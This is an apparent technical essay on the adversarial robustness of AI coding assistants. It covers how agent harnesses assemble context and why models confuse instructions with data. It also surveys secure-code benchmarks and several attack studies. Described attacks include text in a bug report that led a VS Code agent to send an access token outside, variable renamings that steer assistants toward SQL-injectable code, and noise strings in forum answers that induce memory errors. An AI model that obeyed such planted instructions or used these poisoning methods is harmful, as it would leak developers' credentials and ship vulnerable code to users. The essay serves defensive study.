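# Adversarial Robustness of AI Coding Assistants as a Requirement for Software Security

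## Coding assistants, their attackers and what robustness means

A coding assistant is any tool that uses a large language model (LLM) to suggest, write, review or change code. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Early coding assistants completed the line a programmer was typing. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, date that generation to 2020–2022. They place chat assistants that wrote code on request next, and the start of the present generation in 2024. Most well-known tools of this generation, such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, can work as coding agents, which write code, read files, run commands, call other software and edit a project directly.

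Programmers took these tools up quickly. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, citing the toolmaker JetBrains, put coding assistants second in popularity only to chat-based AI tools. (That is a ranking of tools. It leaves open what share of shipped code comes out of them.)

A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write and may never have seen. Some of that text comes from strangers, who can write it to influence the agent. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps its required behaviour when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Attackers rarely need to break into anything before they can supply such inputs to a coding agent.

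### One bug report, from issue to merge

A software project keeps its files in a repository, a shared store that records every change and is usually hosted on a site such as GitHub. Suppose a user finds that the search page crashes and files an issue, a public report on the project's page. On an open project, almost anyone with an account can do this. A developer then tells a coding agent to fix the bug.

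The developer's message reaches the model through the harness, ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of OpenAI's Codex builds that input. Before the developer's message, the harness places general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, any standing instructions it has collected from several sources, and the name of the current folder. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority). The harness in Microsoft's VS Code editor also adds relevant files from the open project, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*. The model's context is all the text it receives for one step.

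Outsiders can already influence the model's input when the assistant gathers context. Many repositories contain rules files, written by the repository's creators, that tell agents how to behave in that project. Source files and comments come from past contributors. Tool descriptions come from the tool's publisher, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. Štorek and colleagues surveyed seven major assistants and found that all of them gathered context automatically and none let the developer view, limit or log what was gathered.

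The model then produces its first output, which in Bolin's account is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it is a request to fetch the issue. The harness fetches the issue and appends it to the context, so the stranger's words become part of the model's input. Some products filter at this stage. According to GitHub's documentation for its Copilot cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers, comments from people without write access to the repository never reach the agent, and the service strips out hidden text such as HTML comments. The visible text of the issue still has to get through because it describes the bug.

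The loop then repeats. The model issues tool calls to search the code, open a file, look up a library's documentation on the web, install a package or run the tests, and the harness carries out each call and returns the result. An outsider can put text in web pages, package documentation and package manifests. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one. A hostile sentence that came in with the third call is therefore still in the prompt at the ninetieth, unless the harness has replaced the conversation with a shorter version to save space.

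Eventually the model proposes an edit, the harness writes it to disk and runs the tests, and the agent sends the developer a final message. The edit becomes a pull request, a proposed change that other people can inspect and comment on. If the harness passes those comments back to the model, they are another source of outside text. GitHub does not let Copilot cloud agent approve or merge its own work, so a human must merge the edit into the main version of the code, which then goes into the product.

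### Why the model has no firm line between instructions and data

In this example, the developer's request is an instruction, while the bug report is data that the agent should use but not obey. The harness can distinguish the two. GitHub's engineers found that VS Code separates user messages from tool results in the request it sends, but that the server then combines them into a single text prompt for the model.

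Programmers have mostly solved the same problem in older software. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's search term into a command written in the database language SQL, so a visitor can type a piece of SQL and have the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database never parses that text as a command. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) points to a similar protection in processors, the marking of memory regions as non-executable, which every major operating system has supported for about twenty years.

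An LLM has no such device. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, with no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Developers can label the data or train the model to give it less weight, but the underlying mechanism still lacks that distinction.

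Zverev and colleagues turned this complaint into something measurable. They treat a model g as a function with two slots, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, a piece of data d, and a short probe x that reads like an instruction. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D measures how different two distributions of outputs are, and E is the average over many triples of task, data and probe. If the model simply runs the two slots together, it behaves identically wherever the probe sits, and the score is zero. A model that obeyed the probe in the instruction slot and merely processed it in the data slot would score high.

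Nobody can compute this measure exactly for a real model, so the paper uses a practical score based on a telltale word. One task in its dataset is to identify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends with a probe, a request to name a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the answer, the model has followed an instruction in the data. The score covers only the cases in which the model produces the telltale word when the probe is in the instruction slot, and it is the share of those cases in which the word is absent when the probe is in the data slot. Over 9,160 such examples, no tested model separated instructions from data well, and rewording the prompt or retraining the model either helped little or made the model less useful. The tested models date from 2024, so the scores themselves are out of date.

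Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide newer evidence about the mechanism in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which examines how a model internally represents who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each role and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the markers differed, the classifiers could not learn from differences in the text itself. When real user messages were then wrapped in the markers for tool output, the classifiers across four models still gave a probability of 76–88% that the text was from a user, and never more than 20% that it was tool output. The phrasing of the text affected the results more than its label did. In a separate test with an agent, planted commands succeeded more often the more strongly the model represented them as coming from the user.

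Those four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the largest commercial models work the same way internally. Frontier models resist many older attacks. Ye and colleagues attribute this mostly to memorized attack patterns, which would help little against an unfamiliar attack. They could not probe frontier models with their classifiers to check this, but the explanation fits what they found in the models they could probe.

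*ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the separation between instructions and data into the model's architecture. It rotates the numerical vectors that represent data, so the same word enters the network in a different form depending on whether it is instruction or data. Existing models can adopt this without repeating their pretraining. The rotation gives the network a cleaner signal than a text label, but training still determines whether and how the later layers use it, whereas a database always enforces the boundary in a parameterised query.

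David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into acting on their behalf. A designer who takes this view assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits the consequences.

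### What counts as robust

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "robustness" to mean a machine-learning system's ability to withstand attacks on its security and privacy. Ordinary inaccuracy is outside its scope. With coding assistants, people often blur the distinction between attacks and ordinary errors, because a flaw in generated code looks the same whether or not an attacker caused it.

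The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let r be a developer's request and P(fail | r) the chance that the assistant does something it must not do. Average quality concerns the average failure rate over ordinary requests, E[ P(fail | r) ]. Now let an attacker supply some material a, chosen from the set A of everything that attacker is able to write. Robustness concerns

E[ max over a in A of P(fail | r, a) ]

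which is the failure rate when the attacker picks the worst available material each time. Suppose an assistant writes an unsafe database query once in a hundred ordinary requests, always because of some odd pattern of names in the surrounding code. Its average record is good. But someone who discovers the pattern and can put it into the repository will get the unsafe query nearly every time. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the principle briefly: "Security is a worst-case property". (Average quality is nothing to boast about either. They cite estimates that models produce vulnerable code in 33–45% of generation tasks, with no attacker present.)

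The separation score of Zverev and colleagues is an average over harmless probes. Although a low score is a bad sign, a high score would not establish robustness, because nobody chose the probes to defeat the model.

Another difference between random error and attack is that running the model again will often expose a random error, while an error caused by an attacker recurs. Štorek and colleagues got GitHub Copilot to write a vulnerable query by renaming one variable in a shared file. The query stayed vulnerable across repeated sessions because the assistant ran at a setting that allows very little randomness. GitHub's engineers made the same observation about VS Code, where the setting that makes answers consistent for programmers also makes attacks reliable.

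Robustness also differs from refusing malicious users. A model trained to refuse turns down harmful requests, such as requests for malware, from a user who is the adversary, whereas in the cases here the user is honest and the adversary is somebody else. The planted instruction may also look innocent. "Upload the build files to this server" is a normal request from a developer but dangerous when it comes from a stranger's bug report. Zverev and colleagues argue that safety training in general teaches a model to reject harmful content, while the defence needed here depends on where an instruction came from. In their example, which involves no malice, a model told only to summarise emails sent a reply because one email asked its human recipient for a confirmation.

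Required behaviour includes completing the task. An agent that ignored the text of the issue would be immune to anything hidden in it, but would not fix the bug.

### The attacker in four parts

A threat model defines the set A in the formula above by stating what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and how often they can try. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a threat model is necessary because, without one, the claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The paper lists the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities as the parts of a threat model. For coding agents, it helps to split capabilities into access and number of attempts, since the two can vary independently.

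Maloyan and Namiot list five attacker goals: stealing data, inserting bad code, gaining higher privileges, disrupting work, and establishing lasting access. An agent may resist one well and another poorly, so calling it "robust" means little unless the goal is specified.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) sets out the scale researchers use to grade an attacker's knowledge. It runs from white-box, where the attacker knows the model and its defences completely, through grey-box and black-box to no-box, where the attacker has neither knowledge nor direct access. Attackers of commercial coding assistants seldom have the model's internals, but they can learn a lot about the software, prompts and settings around it. OpenAI publishes the Codex command-line harness as open source, including its instructions to the model. Štorek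 and colleagues recovered the exact prompt templates and settings of leading assistants by watching the network traffic from their own machines.

Maloyan and Namiot consider three attackers with increasing levels of access. The weakest can only post content: issues, pull requests, comments, documentation and web pages. The second can also publish tools and extensions that developers install, and the strongest can tamper with network connections. Maloyan and Namiot assume that none of the three can alter the system's top-level instructions or intercept the conversation between developer and agent. Štorek and colleagues instead assume a malicious contributor with the right to commit code to the shared repository.

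**Attempts.** If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 63% when p = 1% and n = 100. David C takes some comfort from the need for repeated attempts, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and failed tool calls may expose it early. This helps only if the attacker refines the attack on the victim's system. Organisations tend to standardise on a few assistants, as Štorek and colleagues point out, so an attacker can set up the same assistant on their own system, test the attack there as often as necessary, and use only the working version against the victim.

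Two attackers on the search-page bug might then look like this:

| | Stranger who files the issue | Contributor with commit rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Steal a credential from the developer's machine | Get a vulnerable database query into the product |
| Knowledge | The harness, if its code is public; little about this developer's setup | The repository, and probably which assistant the team uses |
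| Access | The text of one issue | Any shared source file |
| Attempts | Many in rehearsal, few on the real project before someone notices | Many in rehearsal, and each real one looks like routine tidying |

A test that covers only the left-hand column gives no information about the right-hand one.

### Corrupted code and corrupted actions

The two attackers in the table also target different outputs. An agent produces code that ships, and it takes actions while writing that code. An attacker can corrupt either the code or the actions without affecting the other.

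The renamed variable is a case of corrupted code. Nobody's machine was compromised, and the shared file worked exactly as before and contained no instruction for a model to follow. The attack was context poisoning, which means changing what an assistant reads so that its output goes wrong. In this case, a developer asked for an ordinary search feature and the assistant offered a query open to SQL injection. The vendor has since dealt with that case.

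Corrupted actions usually start with indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads an instruction hidden in its task material and follows it as if it came from the user. During GitHub's assessment of VS Code, an engineer planted text in an issue and asked the agent about the issue. The agent read an access token from a local file and sent it to an outside website without asking the developer for confirmation. The attack did not change the project's code. The test used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and GitHub and the VS Code team have since blocked this attack.

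Code can be checked between the edit and the merge by tests, human reviewers and static analysers, which are programs that look for vulnerabilities in code without running it. The difficulty is recognising the flaws, and one that gets through may stay in the product for years. An agent's actions, by contrast, have already taken effect by the time anyone reviews them, so protection has to come beforehand, through limits on what the agent can reach, which commands it can run and where it can send data.

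Neither kind of protection can replace the other. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, credentials and network addresses a program can reach, may keep the token safe, but it doesn't keep the vulnerable query out of the pull request. Code review, however careful, can't recover a stolen token. GitHub's documentation for Copilot cloud agent describes both kinds of protection. By default, the service checks the agent's code with a static analyser, compares new dependencies with a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, and searches for exposed secrets. It also limits the agent's actions by allowing it to push to only one branch, preventing it from running Git commands directly and restricting its internet access.

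Some edits are both text and actions. A change to a configuration file, for example, is also an action if a program reloads the file immediately. In the version of VS Code that GitHub examined, the agent saved its edits to disk before the developer chose to keep or undo them, so a changed setting could take effect before the developer had looked at it. Automated build scripts can likewise run new code before anyone has read it. For this reason, by default, Copilot cloud agent's changes do not trigger a project's automated workflows until a person with write access approves the run.

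The damage from either kind of failure can spread well beyond the developer using the agent. Developers' machines hold tokens for code repositories, keys to cloud services and passwords to internal systems. David C's rule is to estimate the harm from an injected instruction by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent runs commands under a developer's account, the attacker could do roughly whatever the developer can. For example, someone who plants instructions in a bug report could potentially publish a release if the developer has permission to do so.

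Corrupted code ships with the product, so one unsafe query in a web application can expose all its users' records, and one in a popular library can expose every application built on it. Poisoned context also spreads within the project. Once a contributor's change is merged into the main version, every colleague who downloads that version will have an assistant that reads the same altered file.

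## How secure generated code stays when the request changes

To measure how much an attack increases the rate of vulnerable code, researchers need to know how often coding assistants write vulnerable code without an attack. This baseline depends heavily on the tasks researchers choose.

### The rate with no attacker

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six frontier agents on tasks built around 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each vulnerability, they removed the affected code from its project and had the agent write a replacement from a specification that described what the code should do but never mentioned security. The removed code came in three sizes: a few functions, whole files, or a larger part of the project. Some hidden tests then checked that the program worked, and others replayed an attack to see whether the vulnerability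 had come back.

The agents produced working code for 73.6–91.3% of tasks, but code that both worked and withstood the attack for only 16.4–25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that did both, at 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol came close at 24.7%. It produced working code for 89.1% of tasks, so about 72% of its working programs were vulnerable.

Insecure code can easily look finished. In one failed attempt, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports archives of YAML files (structured data stored as text). It compiled the code, wrote its own tests, and fixed a bug in how the code handled corrupt archives. The result passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a default parser that lets an uploaded file control what kinds of objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted parser for the same task and passed every test.

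Some weaknesses were much harder for the agents than others. Across all six agents, about 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was working and secure, compared with 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which a visitor gets the server to contact an address it should refuse, and 0.7% for information exposure. As Wu and colleagues point out, a careful programmer will check array bounds anyway, but deciding which data a reply may reveal requires a policy that the specification didn't include.

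Every task was set at a point where a security mistake had already been found in real software, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary generated code is vulnerable. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, whose Qwen3.8-Max was one of the six agents tested and helped write the tests and specifications. Qwen3.8-Max ranked in the middle, so there is no sign that these connections helped it.

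Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found much lower rates of working but vulnerable code on much smaller tasks. They had 32 models complete 119 single functions, 100 times each, and ran every program against functional tests and an attack. Among the newest flagship models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate, at 13% of samples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 28%. On Wu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 64%. The same model can therefore look fairly safe or very unsafe depending on the tasks, and perhaps also on the harness, since Santos de Moura and colleagues queried the model directly while Wu and colleagues ran it in Codex.

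Libraries also affect how secure generated code is. When the 32 models wrote code to check a signed token, 73% of the working Go programs were vulnerable, compared with only 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to name the signing algorithm before it decodes a token, so almost every Python program checked the token safely.

Companies that sell security tools also publish figures, though they have an interest in the results. Veracode reported in 2025 that models produced vulnerable code in 45% of its tasks. Endor Labs ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex in September 2026 and reported that the code was functional in 82.1% of cases and secure in 34.1%, the same kind of gap that Wu and colleagues found.

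### How separate scores hide a low joint score

Wu and colleagues count a program as a success only if it passes both sets of tests, because a program that does nothing at all would pass every security test. Let Fᵢ be 1 if program i passes its functional tests and 0 if not, and let Sᵢ be the same for security. The secure-and-functional rate over N programs is

SF = (1/N) Σ FᵢSᵢ

Here is an invented batch of 100 programs:

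| | Judged secure | Judged vulnerable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Does not work | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Only 25 of the 100 programs are both functional and secure, but reporting the two scores separately, as 60% functional and 65% secure, would suggest that more than half are usable. The other 40 secure programs are secure because they are broken. For example, a search function that crashes on its first line never sends the database an unsafe query. With these two scores, the share of programs that are both functional and secure could be anywhere from 25% (60 + 65 − 100) to 60% (the smaller score), and this batch is at the minimum.

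If a defence turns 20 of the 35 vulnerable programs into programs that crash, the security score rises from 65% to 85% while the joint rate stays at 25%. The functional score would reveal the problem by falling from 60% to 40%, but only if the researchers measured it on the same tasks. The evaluations of SVEN and SafeCoder, two well-known methods for making models write secure code, measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another.

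### Three defended models and their altered prompts

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) retested SVEN and SafeCoder together with a third method, PromSec. SVEN places a learned set of numbers, called a prefix, in front of the request to steer the model towards secure code. The team ran it on CodeGen models with 350 million to 6.1 billion parameters. SafeCoder retrains a model, in this case CodeLlama-7B, on examples of secure code. PromSec leaves its model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, unchanged and improves the prompt. It has the model write code, checks the code for vulnerabilities, repairs it with a separate network and creates a new prompt from the repaired code. It repeats these steps until it finds no more vulnerabilities or reaches a limit.

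The team kept the tasks and tests fixed and had GPT-4o alter the text and code around them. For all three methods, they inverted security advice, so that a comment about validating input became one about disabling validation, and they rephrased comments as a student's informal questions. For SVEN and SafeCoder, which complete unfinished code, they also removed all comments but one, or turned the remaining comment into a short question. PromSec repairs existing code, so they added reassuring comments, comments naming insecure practices, sample inputs and outputs, and up to 200 lines of code that never runs.

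Tessa and colleagues began with the measures that each method's developers had used. SVEN on the 2.7-billion-parameter model started at 93.7% secure and fell by about 13 points with inverted advice, 9 with the student questions and 2 with the single short question. SafeCoder fell from 89.0% to 80.6% with inverted advice and by less than 3 points with any other change. PromSec's score rose every time, from 88% to as much as 98%. Tessa and colleagues suggest that confusing input triggers extra rounds of repair, but they also distrust the score because it came from a single static analyser, Bandit.

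SVEN also has an opposite prefix that steers the model towards vulnerable code. With that prefix, inverted advice raised the share of secure code from 35.2% to 46.3%. The altered comments seem to have weakened the steering in both directions.

The team then ran all three methods on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose unit tests (small automatic checks) cover functionality and security. The static analysers Bandit and CodeQL also rated the code, as did GPT-4o. The percentages below are shares of all expected outputs, so an empty answer counts against a method.

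| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original request: CodeQL rates it secure | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Original request: does not work | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Passes unit tests, original request | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Passes unit tests, inverted advice | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Passes unit tests, student question | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Published joint rate, original request | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |
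| Published joint rate, inverted advice | 9.3% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Published joint rate, student question | 3.4% | 4.3% | 15.2% |

On the original requests, CodeQL's security rate was 7 to 21 times the share of outputs that passed the unit tests. Part of this multiple is unfair to CodeQL, which doesn't try to check whether code works. But it does show what happens when people treat a clean scan as the whole result. In one case, PromSec produced a function for reading a web request that crashed as soon as it ran, because it treated the request as the wrong kind of object. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. (How far an analyser can serve as a check before release is a separate matter.)

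Tessa and colleagues summarise the second row of the table by saying that 37–60% of "secure" outputs do not work. These percentages are shares of all expected outputs, whether or not CodeQL rated them secure. The other published totals imply that, among outputs CodeQL did rate secure, at least 44% of SafeCoder's, 50% of SVEN's and 59% of PromSec's did not work, so the original claim is, if anything, slightly understated.

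The unit tests also have problems. In one case, the generated code was a standalone script that made a sound encryption key, but it failed the tests because they could not find the function they were meant to call. In another task, which the paper prints in full, the request asks for a login token to be loaded with Python's pickle module, but the test supplies a JSON token, so a program that followed the request would fail. The true rates are probably somewhat higher than the measured ones.

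The published joint rates have a more serious inconsistency. An output should count towards them only if it passes the unit tests, GPT-4o's evaluation and both analysers. The joint rate therefore cannot exceed the rate for the unit tests alone, but it does in every column of the table. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the joint rates match GPT-4o's ratings almost exactly, so they may simply be those ratings. This affects the paper's best-known result, that only 3–17% of outputs are secure and functional under attack. Judged by the unit tests, the range is 1.3–4.8%.

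Most of the fall from around 90% to these figures appears even with the original requests, for which the published joint rate was only 7.0–15.5%. Inverted advice raised that rate for two of the three methods. The unit tests do show a further loss from the alterations. This loss is large for SVEN and PromSec but uncertain for SafeCoder, whose drop from 3.0% to 1.3% is a change from about 20 programs to about 9 out of 670. Some of the loss also comes from empty answers. When given student questions, SafeCoder returned code for only 45.7% of the expected outputs, down from 73.4%. Empty answers are useless to the developer but add no vulnerabilities to the product.

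### How many words it takes

Changing a comment about validation changes what the user is requesting. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) studied smaller changes, in which a user describes the same task in slightly different words. They measured only whether the program still behaved correctly, not whether it remained secure.

Let t be a description of a task, let D be the set of ways a user might word it, and let d(x, t) be the distance between a wording x and the original. The minimal distance to failure is

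Δ(t) = min { d(x, t) : x in D and the model fails on x }

A wording is safe if the model succeeds on it and on every wording closer to t. The maximal safe distance ∇(t) is the distance from t to the furthest safe wording, and the model's robustness is the pair of averages E[∇(t)] and E[Δ(t)]. For images, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts, the two are equal. Sentences change by at least a word at a time, so the two can differ. If the available wordings lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 and the model first fails at 4, the safe distance ∇(t) is 2 and the distance to failure Δ(t) is 4, because there is no wording between them to test.

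The researchers took 900 Java tasks and replaced up to five words in each description with one of their five nearest neighbours in GloVe, which places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. This produced an average of about 236 variants per task. For each of ten distance measures, they sorted the variants by distance from the original and gave them to each model in that order until the generated program behaved differently under automatically generated tests. The four models were Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex (accessed through GitHub Copilot), Llama 2 13B and Falcon.

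On average, the models failed after two or three words had changed, but this figure may overstate their robustness. When the researchers sorted the variants by the number of words changed, the first failure came at 1.1 to 1.4 words, so changing the right word was often enough. Failures came sooner for complex tasks and for topics such as multi-threading. Gemini Pro was the most robust model, although its difference from the others was not statistically significant on most of the distance measures.

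Many of these swaps change the meaning of the request, however. GloVe's second-nearest neighbour for "write" is "read", and in one of the paper's examples the "character" that a program should replace becomes a "protagonist". Ghosh Paul and colleagues deliberately allow such errors because real users make mistakes too. But if a model writes a different program after "write" becomes "read", that program may be a correct response to the new request.

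Chance may also account for some of the failures. The procedure queries the model once for each variant and stops at the first failure, which took about 14 or 15 queries on average. If the model had a 1-in-15 chance of failing on every query, regardless of wording, the procedure would stop after about the same number. Giving the model the original description 15 times would show how much of the effect comes from the changes in wording.

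### When a rewording counts as an attack

Ghosh Paul and colleagues study operational robustness, meaning robustness to natural variation when nobody is trying to cause a failure. Their minimal distance to failure would measure adversarial robustness if D contained the inputs an attacker might produce. The same sentence can belong to both the natural set and the attacker's set, and it is adversarial when someone who wants the model to fail can give it to the model.

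By this standard, Tessa and colleagues tested a mixture of ordinary changes and attacks. Ordinary developers do remove most of the comments from a file, and this change lowered SafeCoder's score by only about 2 points. The student questions are attacks written in a student's voice, although the paper presents them as a test of realistic phrasing. According to the appendix, GPT-4o was instructed to write a request that could plausibly lead a model to produce vulnerable code. The 9 points that SVEN lost on these questions therefore do not measure how it copes with beginners.

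Whether inverted advice is an attack depends on who wrote it, as with the request to upload build files. In Tessa and colleagues' formal threat model, the attacker queries the assistant directly, but such an attacker gains little from vulnerable code they could have written themselves. Tessa and colleagues also describe an attacker who manipulates comments, documentation and issue text that another person's assistant will read, and this description fits the experiment far better.

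The effect of harmless rewording by honest users is therefore part of average quality, as defined by the earlier formulas, and a drop in that average is not evidence of an attack. An attacker can still exploit a rewording that reliably causes a failure, because a reviewer will probably let an innocent-looking change through. One example is the renamed variable that led GitHub Copilot to write a vulnerable query.

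### From older models to frontier agents

The models in both robustness studies are old, and most are small. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, SVEN's 2.7-billion-parameter model solved 11.7% on the first attempt, and SafeCoder's model solved 35.9%. Models this weak produce a lot of broken code whatever the prompt. Frontier agents got most of Wu and colleagues' much larger tasks working, so the finding that 37–60% of outputs do not work is out of date. The 7-to-21-fold gap between CodeQL and the unit tests is probably out of date too, because broken code accounted for much of it.

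The gap between working code and secure code has been more persistent. Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven families of models over three generations. They found that the newest flagship in every family wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did, but none had closed the gap. OpenAI's gap narrowed by about 20 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and did not narrow further with GPT-5.6 Sol. For nearly every model in every generation, most working programs that logged outside text failed to remove line breaks from it, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

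Some newer models also write code with weaknesses that their predecessors' code didn't have. In one group of tasks, code from older Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships searched for plain text. Code from the newest flagships treats the user's search term as a pattern to match, so an attacker can submit a pattern that ties up the server. Greater skill may have made the code less secure here, since a better programmer might well choose the more flexible search.

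Model size is a poor predictor of the gap. Santos de Moura and colleagues found no significant difference in the gap in 13 of 22 comparisons between a flagship and its smaller sibling. The smaller model was worse in eight of the remaining nine. A result from a small model of the current generation may therefore be useful evidence about its larger sibling, while a result from CodeGen is much weaker evidence.

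Frontier agents also still respond to what the request says about security. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code to every task and reran four agents. The joint rate rose by 15 to 21 points for three of them but by only 1 point for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the share of working code hardly changed. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found a similar benefit when agents wrote web back ends. It also found, in tests that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, that insecure surrounding code made agents' C and C++ code less secure.

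GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2% with the added security reminder, so it could write secure code for many tasks where it had not done so unasked. Wu and colleagues did not test a sentence meant to make the code less secure. Such a sentence could lower the score on the plain request by at most 24.7 points. A developer who relies on the reminder has more to lose, because an attacker who managed to cancel its effect could lower the score by another 21.5 points.

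## Flaws planted through shared code, web pages and training data

The rewording experiments mostly changed the developer's own request, which an outside attacker seldom controls. An attacker can leave the request alone and change something else that shapes the model's answer, such as a file in the shared repository, a web page that the assistant fetches, or the data that trained the model. The aim is a vulnerable suggestion that the developer accepts. (Attackers can also hide instructions that make an agent act, or register packages that models invent, but those attacks do their damage by other means.)

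### Harmless edits to shared code

Štorek and colleagues led GitHub Copilot to write an unsafe database query by renaming a variable. Their attack, which they call XOXO, for cross-origin context poisoning, uses only edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable or a function. The model's context does not show who wrote which part.

The attacker has to guess what the colleague will write next and which files the assistant will read at that moment. Issue trackers and feature requests help with the first guess. In the Copilot case, the web framework's conventions made it easy to predict which file would hold the new search feature. The query was still unsafe after Štorek and colleagues moved the renamed variable to another file and imported it from there.

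Nobody can tell from reading a file which new name will change the model's answer, so the attacker searches for one on a private copy of the victim's set-up. The search tries single renamings and records the model's confidence in each answer, measured by the average log-probability of its tokens. If no single renaming produces a bad answer, the search combines renamings, beginning with those that lowered confidence most. Two renamings that each lower confidence usually lower it further together, and less confident answers are more often wrong. The search needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models. Without confidence as a guide, trying renamings did at most about 9 percentage points worse on the open models.

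The main experiment tested eight models, including GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. Each prompt contained a small Python task and three other solved problems, which stood in for the shared code. The attack succeeded on an average of 73.20% of the tasks that a model had first answered correctly. This figure averages results from three sets of tasks. On two sets, any bug counted as a success, and the average was 83.67%. On the third, an attack succeeded only if the program passed every functional test but failed a security test, and the average was 52.26%. Results on that set ranged from about 28% for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B to 66.67% for DeepSeek Coder, with GPT 4.1 at 50% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 at 40%.

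These figures are the shares of tasks on which at least one attempt worked. Planting a vulnerability took thousands of queries on average (4,144 for GPT 4.1), so a colleague's innocent renaming will seldom introduce one. Štorek and colleagues consider their set-up conservative because the surrounding code had little to do with the task. But the prompt told the model to follow that code's naming conventions, which may have given the names more influence than they have in an ordinary project.

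The resulting program is usually missing something. After one renaming, GPT 4.1 left out a check for line breaks in user-supplied text for an HTTP header, so an attacker could forge part of the server's response. The program otherwise worked. A missing check is harder for a reviewer to spot than a dangerous function call because there is no suspicious line to look at. The ordinary bugs could be just as hard to notice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 wrote a function for differentiating polynomials that failed only when the input had a single term.

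An XOXO attacker needs commit rights and a good copy of the victim's context. Štorek and colleagues concede that a renaming found on the attacker's machine may not work on the victim's. It can also stop working if the model changes. Retraining models on examples of the attack did not stop it. The experiment used single functions and models that are now much less capable than the best available, so it doesn't show how a current coding agent would fare. An agent that runs the tests and revises its work would probably catch many of the bugs. It would be less likely to catch the vulnerabilities, which are constructed to pass the functional tests.

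### Answers planted on the web

An attacker without commit rights can still plant a flaw by posting on a public forum, because assistants search the web when a question goes beyond what the model knows. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, called HACKODE. The attacker answers a programming question with correct code and adds a comment containing a string that looks like noise. When the assistant fetches the answer, the string leads the model to write nearly the same code with one small error. In the paper's main example, the model's version copies one value too many into a block of memory. Writing past the end of the block can let an attacker take control of the program.

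The attacker generates the noise with an automated search against an open-weight model. The search adjusts the string until the model writes the flawed version, then repeats this with varied questions and prompt layouts, because the attacker doesn't know how the victim's assistant words its prompts. The finished strings averaged 33 tokens, about 3% of the model's input. Zeng and colleagues infer from this small share that nobody will notice them, but a person reading the forum answer doesn't see the rest of the input, so a line of gibberish in a short code sample could easily stand out.

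Across four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on an average of 84.29% of 35 real Stack Overflow questions. Zeng and colleagues then tried the successful strings on new wordings and layouts, where they worked 57.97% of the time. That rate drops to about 49% if the questions for which the search found no working string are counted as failures.

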